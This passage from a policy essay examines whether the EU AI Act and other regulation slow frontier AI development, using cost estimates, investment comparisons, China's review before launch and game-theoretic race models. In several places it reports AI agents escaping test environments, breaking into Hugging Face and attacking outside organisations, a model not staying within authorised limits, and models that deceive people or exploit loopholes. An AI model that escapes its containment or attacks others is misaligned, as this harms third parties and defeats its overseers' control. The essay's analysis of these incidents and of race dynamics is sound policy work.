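The Act doesn't explain in detail how to test a model or assess a risk, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing risks, gives the AI Office a report on each new model, and reports incidents within two to 15 days, depending on their severity. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act.

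Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation, and no Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

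### Recall without prior approval

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Based on its revenue in early 2026, OpenAI could pay about $750 million. For Mistral AI, 3% would be about $12 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. The European company could therefore lose a slightly larger share of its revenue than its American rival.

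The Commission can also demand documents and obtain access to the model for its own evaluation. If that evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. *Article 93* of the AI Act also lets it ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before the Commission makes these requests, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine.

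Under the AI Act, a developer can release a model without waiting for officials to respond, so these requirements are not a form of prior approval. A model can stay on sale even if officials never open the developer's report, whereas a licensing rule would keep it off the market until they approved an application.

The power to recall models could still influence releases. Recalling a model after thousands of businesses had built products on it would do more damage than refusing it before launch, so a cautious developer might consult the AI Office first and hold the model back if officials seemed worried. That would be a mild form of de facto licensing, but it would depend on whether developers believed the Commission would use the power. So far they have had only a warning. On 11 September 2026 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that the Commission could restrict or recall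 models "in extreme cases". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

### Delays for high-risk uses and questions for developers

Regnier was answering a question about AI agents that had escaped from tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. These incidents came as the EU was relaxing other parts of the AI Act.

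Legislators passed the AI part of the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, separately from the GDPR changes, which they are still negotiating. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start in August 2026. Companies now have until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* links the original proposal for a delay to technical standards and assessment bodies not being ready, and notes that the delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The EU has thus given more time to the many companies that use AI in sensitive decisions, but kept the original timetable for the few frontier developers.

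The Omnibus also banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of turnover.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. He describes its approach until then as very cooperative. The Commission later confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, and dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that several were Chinese.

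The Commission has few people for this work. The headline of *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) puts the new enforcement team at 38 officials, little more than one per company that received a request. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030. A small staff makes surprise inspections unlikely, but it could also make each case slower.

On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents involving escaped agents had occurred and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also described testing by outside experts as a duty under the AI Act, though on CSIS's reading only the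 voluntary code requires it.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research or development before putting them on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites legal experts who conclude that a model still in testing is exempt. A Commission official replied that the Act starts to apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale.

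A court may have to decide whether the EU AI Act covers testing or only released models. The answer matters for a lead in frontier AI because a rule that covers only released models can delay sales, while one that covers testing could slow research. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

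### What the Act has cost

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's compliance costs don't cover frontier models. They date from 2021, when the Commission's proposal dealt with high-risk uses and legislators had not yet added the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission assumed that an average high-risk system cost €170,000. It estimated that complying would add €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's cost.

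The Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the think tank ITIF, made a much more alarming forecast the same year. It predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. A small company with one high-risk system might have to pay up to €400,000.

Much of the difference comes from what each side assumed companies already did. The largest expense is a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing and checking products. A maker of medical devices already has one, but a young software company may have to create one. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the cost study behind the Commission's figures, objected that the Center had treated a worst case as typical.

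The total also depends on how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15% to qualify, but when the German organisation appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in late 2022, a third thought their own systems would. Half expected the Act to slow innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU. They were responding to a draft, though, and people who worry about a law have more reason to answer a survey about it. Start-ups could also say they were considering a move without being likely to make one. The survey is therefore better evidence of confusion about the high-risk category than of how many companies would leave.

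The only cost figure available here for frontier developers is Alexander's guess of $25 million a year for safety testing. Even if the EU's longer list of risks doubled that cost, OpenAI or Google would barely notice. For Mistral AI, $25 million would be about 6% of annual revenue. If the guess is roughly right, the frontier duties will hardly slow the American leaders but could burden the European company most likely to challenge them.

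Developers' statements don't settle whether the AI Act explains Europe's lag. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. According to a Reuters article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, OpenAI's chief executive had suggested two years earlier that the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply. OpenAI stayed and signed the code, which it called a practical way to meet the EU's rules. Companies make such statements while lobbying over the rules, so what they do afterwards is more informative.

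### Products that arrived late

Some AI products reached Europe late, and companies have often cited regulation. Anthropic opened its Claude website in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but not in the EU until May 2024. Britain had kept data protection rules close to the GDPR, so those rules can't explain the ten-month gap. The cause may have been worry about the coming AI Act, or a small company's decision to begin with English speakers.

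OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025. People in Britain, which has no AI Act, also had to wait until February, so the Act can't have been the only reason for the delay. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its main complaint at the time was about data protection law.

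All these decisions came before the AI Act's model duties applied. The Act could still have influenced them, since companies can react to a law in advance, but the timing makes it hard to separate its effect from that of the GDPR or ordinary business choices. As with the DMA delays, a late release in Europe doesn't show that a company developed its model more slowly.

### Investment before and after

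No good causal estimate of the AI Act's effect on investment is possible yet, as a simple difference-in-differences calculation shows. Private AI investment in Europe grew by 7% to $20.9 billion in 2025, the year the Act's duties for AI models began. The calculation compares that total with what it would have been if European investment had grown as fast as investment elsewhere.

| Comparison country | Growth in 2025 | Europe's investment at that rate | Apparent loss |
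|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 160% | $50.8 billion | $29.9 billion |
| China | 32% | $25.8 billion | $4.9 billion |

The apparent loss is six times as large when Europe is compared with the United States as when it is compared with China. The method works only if Europe would have followed the same trend as the comparison country without the Act, and there is little reason to believe that for either country. A few huge deals drove the American increase, and China has strict rules of its own.

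Even a better comparison country would leave two problems. Like the GDPR, the Act affects the comparison group, because it covers foreign developers who sell in Europe. Investors have also known about it since the Commission proposed it in April 2021, so it is hard to say when its effect should begin. Comparing European start-ups just above and below the high-risk boundary might eventually be more convincing, but the high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027.

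In the same figures, private AI investors put nearly 14 times as much money into the United States as into Europe in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which defends regulation, that investment flows toward regulated markets. Its other claim, that clear rules help companies by reducing uncertainty, may well be right. The article also cites research on environmental law, including a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Those results are reassuring about factories that have to control their pollution, but they don't tell us much about companies that may be only months ahead of their rivals.

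### Draghi and Bradford on Europe's weakness

Much of the argument that regulation holds Europe back comes from Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank. In *The Future of European Competitiveness*, his 2024 report for the Commission, he counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. A start-up must therefore comply with the AI Act as well as the GDPR, national rules and each regulator's interpretation of them. He thought this burden was especially harmful to young technology companies.

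This is a stronger argument than one about the AI Act alone, because the laws may be unbearable together even if each is bearable by itself. Moderate burdens can add up, as in the earlier calculation for ten rules that each raise training costs by 10%. But a count of laws doesn't measure their cost. Some of the 100 hardly affect AI companies, and some replace 27 national laws with a single European law, which saves money for anyone who sells across borders.

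Draghi blamed a lack of investment as well as regulation. Europe attracts only about 5% of the world's venture capital, he noted, compared with 52% for the United States. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. He estimated that the EU needed another €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the Commission's attempt to turn his report into policy began as simplification and became deregulation. Simplifying rules may have moved faster than raising investment because it costs governments less.

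In "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation" (2024), Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford argues that Europe's gap with the United States comes mainly from differences deeper than technology law, and she focuses on four of them.

Europe lacks a true single market. An American start-up can offer the same product in English to more than 300 million people, while a European one soon has to deal with other languages, tax systems and consumer laws. Europe's capital markets are also smaller and more divided than America's. European households save a great deal, but they keep much of it in bank deposits, and banks are poorly suited to financing companies that will probably fail but could become enormous.

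Bankruptcy law and attitudes to failure affect who is willing to start such a company. American law lets many failed entrepreneurs clear their debts within months and try again. In Germany, people generally had to wait up to six years until a reform cut the period to three. Bradford's fourth difference is that the United States has been much better at attracting skilled people from abroad. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) supports her, reporting that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad and that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born.

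Bradford shows that Europe has enough problems besides digital regulation to explain a large gap. She doesn't measure how much each contributes, so she can't rule out that regulation contributes too. Graylin and Rosenwasser want more AI regulation in the United States, yet they too see Europe's shortage of frontier companies as a warning about over-regulation, and they say limited venture capital made the shortage worse.

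Draghi and Bradford both blame scarce capital and a fragmented market for Europe's lag, and they differ mainly over how much weight to give digital rules. Several of Bradford's causes are also matters of law. Bankruptcy rules are regulation in the broad sense, and so are the labour laws that reduced radical innovation in Griffith and Macartney's research. A government that accepted her whole argument could still decide to deregulate, but it would start with company and employment law rather than safety tests for AI.

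### Energy and computing power

A rough calculation suggests that Europe's high electricity prices alone are less of a handicap in AI than they seem. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and AI data centres use a great deal of it.

If an AI chip, with its cooling and its share of the server, draws 1.4 kilowatts all year, it uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours. That electricity costs about $980 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and $2,450 at 20 cents. If the chip, server and building cost $10,000 a year, the higher electricity price raises the total by about 13%. By the compute formula, assuming fivefold annual growth, that increase equals just under a month of lead. This is more than Alexander's estimate for safety rules but far less than Europe's lag behind the frontier. A company that has to wait years for a grid connection would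 lose much more, because it couldn't run the chips until it was connected.

The shortage of computing power itself is much larger. The United States has at least 14 times as much AI compute as the EU, which is equivalent to a lag of about 20 months under the formula. As with China, national totals are only a rough guide, and some of the chips in Europe belong to American companies.

Europe's shortage of compute partly results from its earlier failure to grow large technology companies. It has none with profits like those that paid for the American data centres, so its AI developers depend on outside investors or rent compute from American companies. If regulation caused the shortage, it must have done so mostly by preventing such companies from growing in Europe years ago.

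### When Europe fell behind

Amazon, Google and Facebook all started between 1994 and 2004, long before the GDPR. European law was not especially strict on internet companies then. A directive from 2000 protected online services from much of the liability for what their users posted, as American law did. A 1995 directive required each country to pass its own data protection law, but member states enforced these laws unevenly and with small fines, so the directive is hard to blame for the absence of a European Amazon.

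Europe also missed an early chance in AI before the EU began to regulate it. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was one of the world's leading AI laboratories when Google bought it in 2014. Britain was still in the EU, the GDPR was four years from taking effect, and the Commission had not proposed any AI law. DeepMind had the talent, but it found the money and computing power it wanted in California.

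Europe was also far behind in compute before the AI Act. In January 2020, the EU had about 9% of the American total, according to the Federal Reserve's figures. It has less than 7% in the newer estimates. The sources differ, so the apparent decline may not be real, but most of the gap clearly existed 15 months before the Commission proposed the Act and less than two years after the GDPR began to apply.

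These dates are strong evidence that the AI Act was not the original cause of Europe's lag, but weaker evidence about whether it prevents Europe from catching up. Europe may have fallen behind for other reasons and still be slowed by the Act. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave new companies an opening just as European legislators were debating how to regulate them. Mistral AI's founders took that opening, leaving Google DeepMind and Meta to start the company in Paris in 2023, under the GDPR and during negotiations over the AI Act, but its revenue is still less than 2% of OpenAI's.

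### Countries with lighter rules

Japan and Canada lack strict AI laws, but neither has a company on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, which suggests that strict rules are not the main obstacle to producing frontier developers. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and contains no fines. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Both countries have excellent researchers, and Canadian universities helped invent modern machine learning. Japan's Sakana does claim "frontier capability" for one of its models.

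Light rules are therefore not enough to create a leading developer. The comparison doesn't rule out harm from strict rules, because Japan and Canada also have less venture capital and computing power than the United States and may lag for that reason.

Britain is a closer match for the EU, since it shares much of Europe's economic history and kept a version of the GDPR but has no equivalent of the AI Act. It attracted $5.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, or about $85 a person, compared with at most about $33 in the EU and about $840 in the United States. The AI Act may explain some of Britain's lead over the EU, but Britain was a centre for technology investment long before the Act. Even if the Act caused the whole difference, which is very unlikely, removing it would close about 6% of the EU's gap with the United States ($52 of $807 a person).

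### China's review before launch

China has stayed near the frontier while requiring review before release, which counts against the view that such review must make a country fall behind. Its generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, are stricter about this than the EU's. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that every AI service open to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before it launches. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had completed the process. Developers must also display the filing number on their products.

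The review covers training data, security and above all what a model will say. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, ranging from content that threatens state power to discrimination and violations of privacy. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer. Developers must also check samples of the training data for illegal content. They submit the results to a local office of the regulator, which passes them to the national office, and officials may test the model themselves.

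How long government approval takes in China is uncertain. Baidu, the country's largest search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, when the government approved the first group of services. The gap was five and a half months, but the rules took effect only in its last few weeks. An employee of another AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that his firm had failed its first review without learning exactly why, and that the whole process took months. These are individual cases from the system's early days, and a large company submitting its tenth model may wait much less.

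Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release "can coexist with a fast-moving industry". The evidence supports that modest claim. Chinese developers have stayed an average of seven months behind the American frontier under a permission requirement that the EU has never imposed on general-purpose models. Their record is hard to reconcile with the argument that any approval rule would destroy a country's AI industry.

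The Chinese case is much weaker evidence of how heavily an American or European licence would burden developers. The Chinese rules apply to services for the public in China. A laboratory can train a model, use it for its own research or offer it only to customers abroad without completing the filing, so the review needn't interrupt work on the next model. The tests also largely concern political speech. A developer can often meet such requirements by filtering questions and answers, whereas a model that can find dangerous software flaws may need weeks of expert testing and expensive changes.

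The count of 700 leaves out models that companies abandoned or never submitted, and it mixes a few frontier models with hundreds of smaller ones, many of them for specialised uses. China also differs from Europe in other ways that help its developers, including a huge domestic market in one main language, plentiful engineers, large technology companies and a state that wants the industry to succeed. China might have moved faster without the filing system. Analysts usually date models from their release, so a review lasting several months could account for part of the seven-month lag. To find out, they would need to know when developers finished each model as well as when officials allowed its launch.

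## Why competition can produce too little safety

A rule that slows developers down may still be worth having if competition would otherwise push them into risks that none of them wants. A developer that tests a model for another month bears the full cost in wages, computing power and lost sales, but if the testing prevents an accident, most of the benefit may go to other people.

Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $100 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would do $30 billion of damage, including $5 billion to the developer through lost customers and court awards. The testing prevents $300 million of expected damage but saves the developer only $50 million, so a developer that considers only its own costs will skip the testing. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Governments usually respond by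 making the company pay for the harm or by requiring the precaution.

A monopolist would also have this reason to be careless. Competition adds another reason, because a month of testing also gives rivals a month to win customers who may never come back.

Gan (2026) tries to measure the two effects separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three laboratories advance from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. When the laboratories compete, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace best for all three together, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. Even purely selfish laboratories would prefer that pace, because it is calculated without counting harm to anyone else.

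The contest for first place accounts for 65% of the extra risk and the externality for the rest, averaged over the two orders in which the effects can be removed. These numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make laboratories spend half their compute on research, so a large role for the contest is partly assumed. With a starting risk of 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

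### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

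A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that ability affects who wins more than taking safety risks does.

In a race between two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both start with a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8, so this adds 0.008 to its expected payoff. Its wins also end in disaster one percentage point more often, which subtracts 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety level, and its rival has the same reason to do so.

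The temptation disappears at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. For n teams the formula is:

Safety = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Here that gives 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time and each team wins safely 25% of the time. If both took full precautions, each would win safely 50% of the time. Cutting corners halves both teams' chances of winning safely without giving either an advantage. A rule that held both to full precautions would restore those chances.

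Knowledge can make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety level in this example is x/2. The more capable team always wins, with an average capability of two-thirds and an average safety level of one-third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows. That lead averages one-third, and the chance of disaster is again 67%. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these results for other cases:

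| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 3, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Antitrust policy that increases the number of frontier developers could therefore improve or reduce safety, though in most of these cases it would reduce it.

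The result about information doesn't count against transparency rules such as S.B. 53, because it concerns knowledge of capability, while those rules mainly reveal safety practices. Teams in this model also cannot make and check promises. Gan describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to sustain a joint slowdown. In Gan's own model, laboratories that immediately published every capability finding would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead.

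Real developers also compete for more than one prize. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars a year and release new AI systems repeatedly, so coming second would not ruin either company. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that existing models of competition focus on winner-takes-all races, while real companies can also share safety tests or agree to share profits. Winner-takes-all models overstate the danger if second place is profitable.

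### When regulating a race helps or harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a regulator should intervene in a race. Developers in the model advance in rounds towards a large prize. Those who skip precautions move faster by a factor s, but run a risk p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. The paper compares the strategy that spreads with the one that would be best for developers as a group.

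When the prize is close, safety is better for the group if the risk of a setback, p, is greater than 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones. Above that level, developers who are all unsafe lose more to setbacks than they gain in speed. But safe strategies spread only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). This threshold is much higher because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, safety is better for the group above a 33% risk but spreads only above 78%.

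| Risk of a setback | Best for the group | What developers choose | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

A rule helps across a wider range when precautions slow developers less. If skipping precautions makes a developer only 2% faster, which is closer to Alexander's estimate of what testing adds to training costs, the thresholds are 2% and 67%. More competitors also widen the range, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and wins.

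When the prize is far away, developers may instead be too cautious if the risk is low, because they care more about earnings in each round and the chance of being caught cutting corners on safety. Close monitoring can then make the group worse off. A regulator therefore needs to know both how near the prize is and how dangerous the work is.

Han and colleagues count only developers' gains and losses. If an accident also harms the public, a rule becomes worthwhile at a lower risk, so 33% shouldn't be the threshold for policy. Their argument against regulating harmless risk-taking still holds.

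*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes avoiding that mistake by letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and sanctioning only those who sign and then break it. In the paper's model, this works well in every kind of short race. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Gan points out that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no sanctions and no limit on speed.

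*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some experimental evidence. Participants were paired and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved them one step forward. An unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

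The researchers predicted that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would explain their choices, but neither prediction held. In a later analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent made one. Participants who were ahead tended to choose more safely, but this tendency was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses failed, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment. The participants also risked only their own winnings, and people might behave differently if a mistake could hurt others.

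### What developers did in 2026

The behaviour of AI companies is more direct evidence. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Competition clearly weakened this safety commitment, since the company's caution now depends on how far ahead it is. The leader in the two-team model behaves the same way when each team knows both teams' capabilities.

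In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes as slowing development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, industry-wide coordination on speed, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Both chief executives thus accepted a check that would slow development little, but treated speed itself as a matter for collective action.

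The externality argument predicts this behaviour, but companies could have other reasons for it. A company near the front might like a slowdown because it would preserve its position. An antitrust authority might also see an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel, which gives companies a legal reason to want the government involved.

Companies also slowed down when no law required it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved a release planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused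 some of its riskier training for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown and gave Meta's delay of a model as an example.

These decisions refute the simplest version of the argument, that no company ever gives up speed on its own. They are weaker evidence that companies can do without rules. OpenAI and Anthropic paused only after incidents and decided for themselves when to resume. Fear of lawsuits or new laws may also have influenced them. A two-week pause is also fairly short, about 7% of the average American lead over China in model capability. We don't know whether any of these companies would stop for six months while its rivals carried on.

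### Abiri's three premises

A government could accept that competition makes companies careless and still refuse to regulate them because it believes national security requires speed. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters think each extra month of speed adds more to security than oversight would, so a country should win first and make rules later. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules cause serious delay, and arriving first makes a country safer, and he rejects all three premises.

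In discussing how long a lead can last, Abiri notes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The United States had about ten times China's computing power at the time. Abiri attributes the convergence partly to the price of running a model at a given level of performance, which fell 280-fold in under two years. Knowledge also spreads through open models and researchers who change jobs.

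An individual model doesn't stay ahead for long. MMLU scores left little room for a gap because they were already close to the maximum, but Epoch AI finds an average lead of seven months since 2023. A country whose companies keep releasing the next model first can hold a lead for years, even if rivals soon match each model. Any delay also matters more when the lead is short.

Abiri's evidence on delay comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies try out new products under supervision. It cut authorisation time by 40%, and participants raised about 15% more money. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and later reforms. These examples show that a regulator with enough staff and fixed deadlines can cause much less delay. But both compare a fast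 approval procedure with a slow one, so they don't show whether approval is faster than no approval. Abiri accepts that bad rules are expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

Abiri expects unregulated AI to spread disinformation and help with cyberattacks in the near term, and to help small groups make biological weapons in the medium term. In the long term, he fears that countries will race to deploy systems nobody can control. Supporters of speed reply that democracies must build such systems first to give them good values. Abiri answers that a country without safeguards would soon lose control of its models through leaks and copying.

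His example of Llama 3's weights leaking within days is wrong. Meta published those weights itself, and the model that leaked was the first LLaMA, in 2023. His wider point is still plausible, because being first gives a country little protection if its rivals can steal the result.

Supporters of speed also say that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. Abiri replies that developers already have full access and still can't stop their models from deceiving people or exploiting loopholes, and that regulation can allow research to continue. He cites biologists in the 1970s, who halted some experiments on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on containment rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. He also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which channelled research into defence, in reply to those who fear that a cautious country would lose its advantage for good.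 Both precedents rested on international agreement, though, so we can't infer from them what happens when one country restrains itself and its main rival doesn't.

### Rivals that a national rule can't bind

A government can impose its rules on foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU does, but it can't control what they train at home. If American developers slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the United States might lose its lead without making the world much safer. China's filing system wouldn't stop a laboratory there from training a dangerous model.

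In the two-team race, the outcome depends on how the rival responds. Suppose a law makes the home team take full precautions and the foreign team knows it. This gives the foreign team a head start, so it has less need to cut corners, and its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82.

| Rule and response | Home team comes first | Home team wins safely | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
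| No rule | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Home team fully safe, foreign team adjusts | 33% | 33% | 12% |
| Home team fully safe, foreign team stays at 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 44% |

If the foreign team slows in response to the home team, the home team comes first less often but is more likely to win safely. If the foreign team doesn't slow, the home team gives up most of its chance of winning and the world is hardly safer. Gan finds that when one laboratory adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way to it. Even this partial slowing depends on how the prize is divided, and rivals may not slow at all.

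Two countries might still have selfish reasons to stop together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that loses the race without a disaster still gets part of the prize, and the larger that part is, the less reason the country has to risk disaster to come first. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world would therefore have more reason to race than one that expects the winner to gain a modest advantage.

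People who favour a national rule have three main replies to this objection.

**A lead can give developers time for safety work.** In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leading company advances its AI a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The company behind always races. Similarly, a country with a seven-month lead could spend three months on testing and still be four months ahead. A single company usually can't do this, because its nearest domestic competitor may be only weeks behind. A rule that binds all the country's developers stops them from overtaking one another while they spend part of the national lead on testing.

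According to this reply, the rule does shrink the lead, but the added safety is worth it. Yet seven months of delay may add little safety. In Gan's scenario, the first month of extra delay by all three laboratories lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 73%. Lowering it to 4% takes 51 extra months, more than seven times the American lead. If that scenario is roughly right, the United States couldn't make AI safe just by giving up its lead and would need an agreement with China.

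**An accident can destroy a lead.** Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that governments overreact to catastrophes, and that even a small AI accident could do to the AI industry what the 11 September 2001 attacks did to aviation. He thinks halving the near-term chance of a catastrophe would probably justify adding 1% to training costs.

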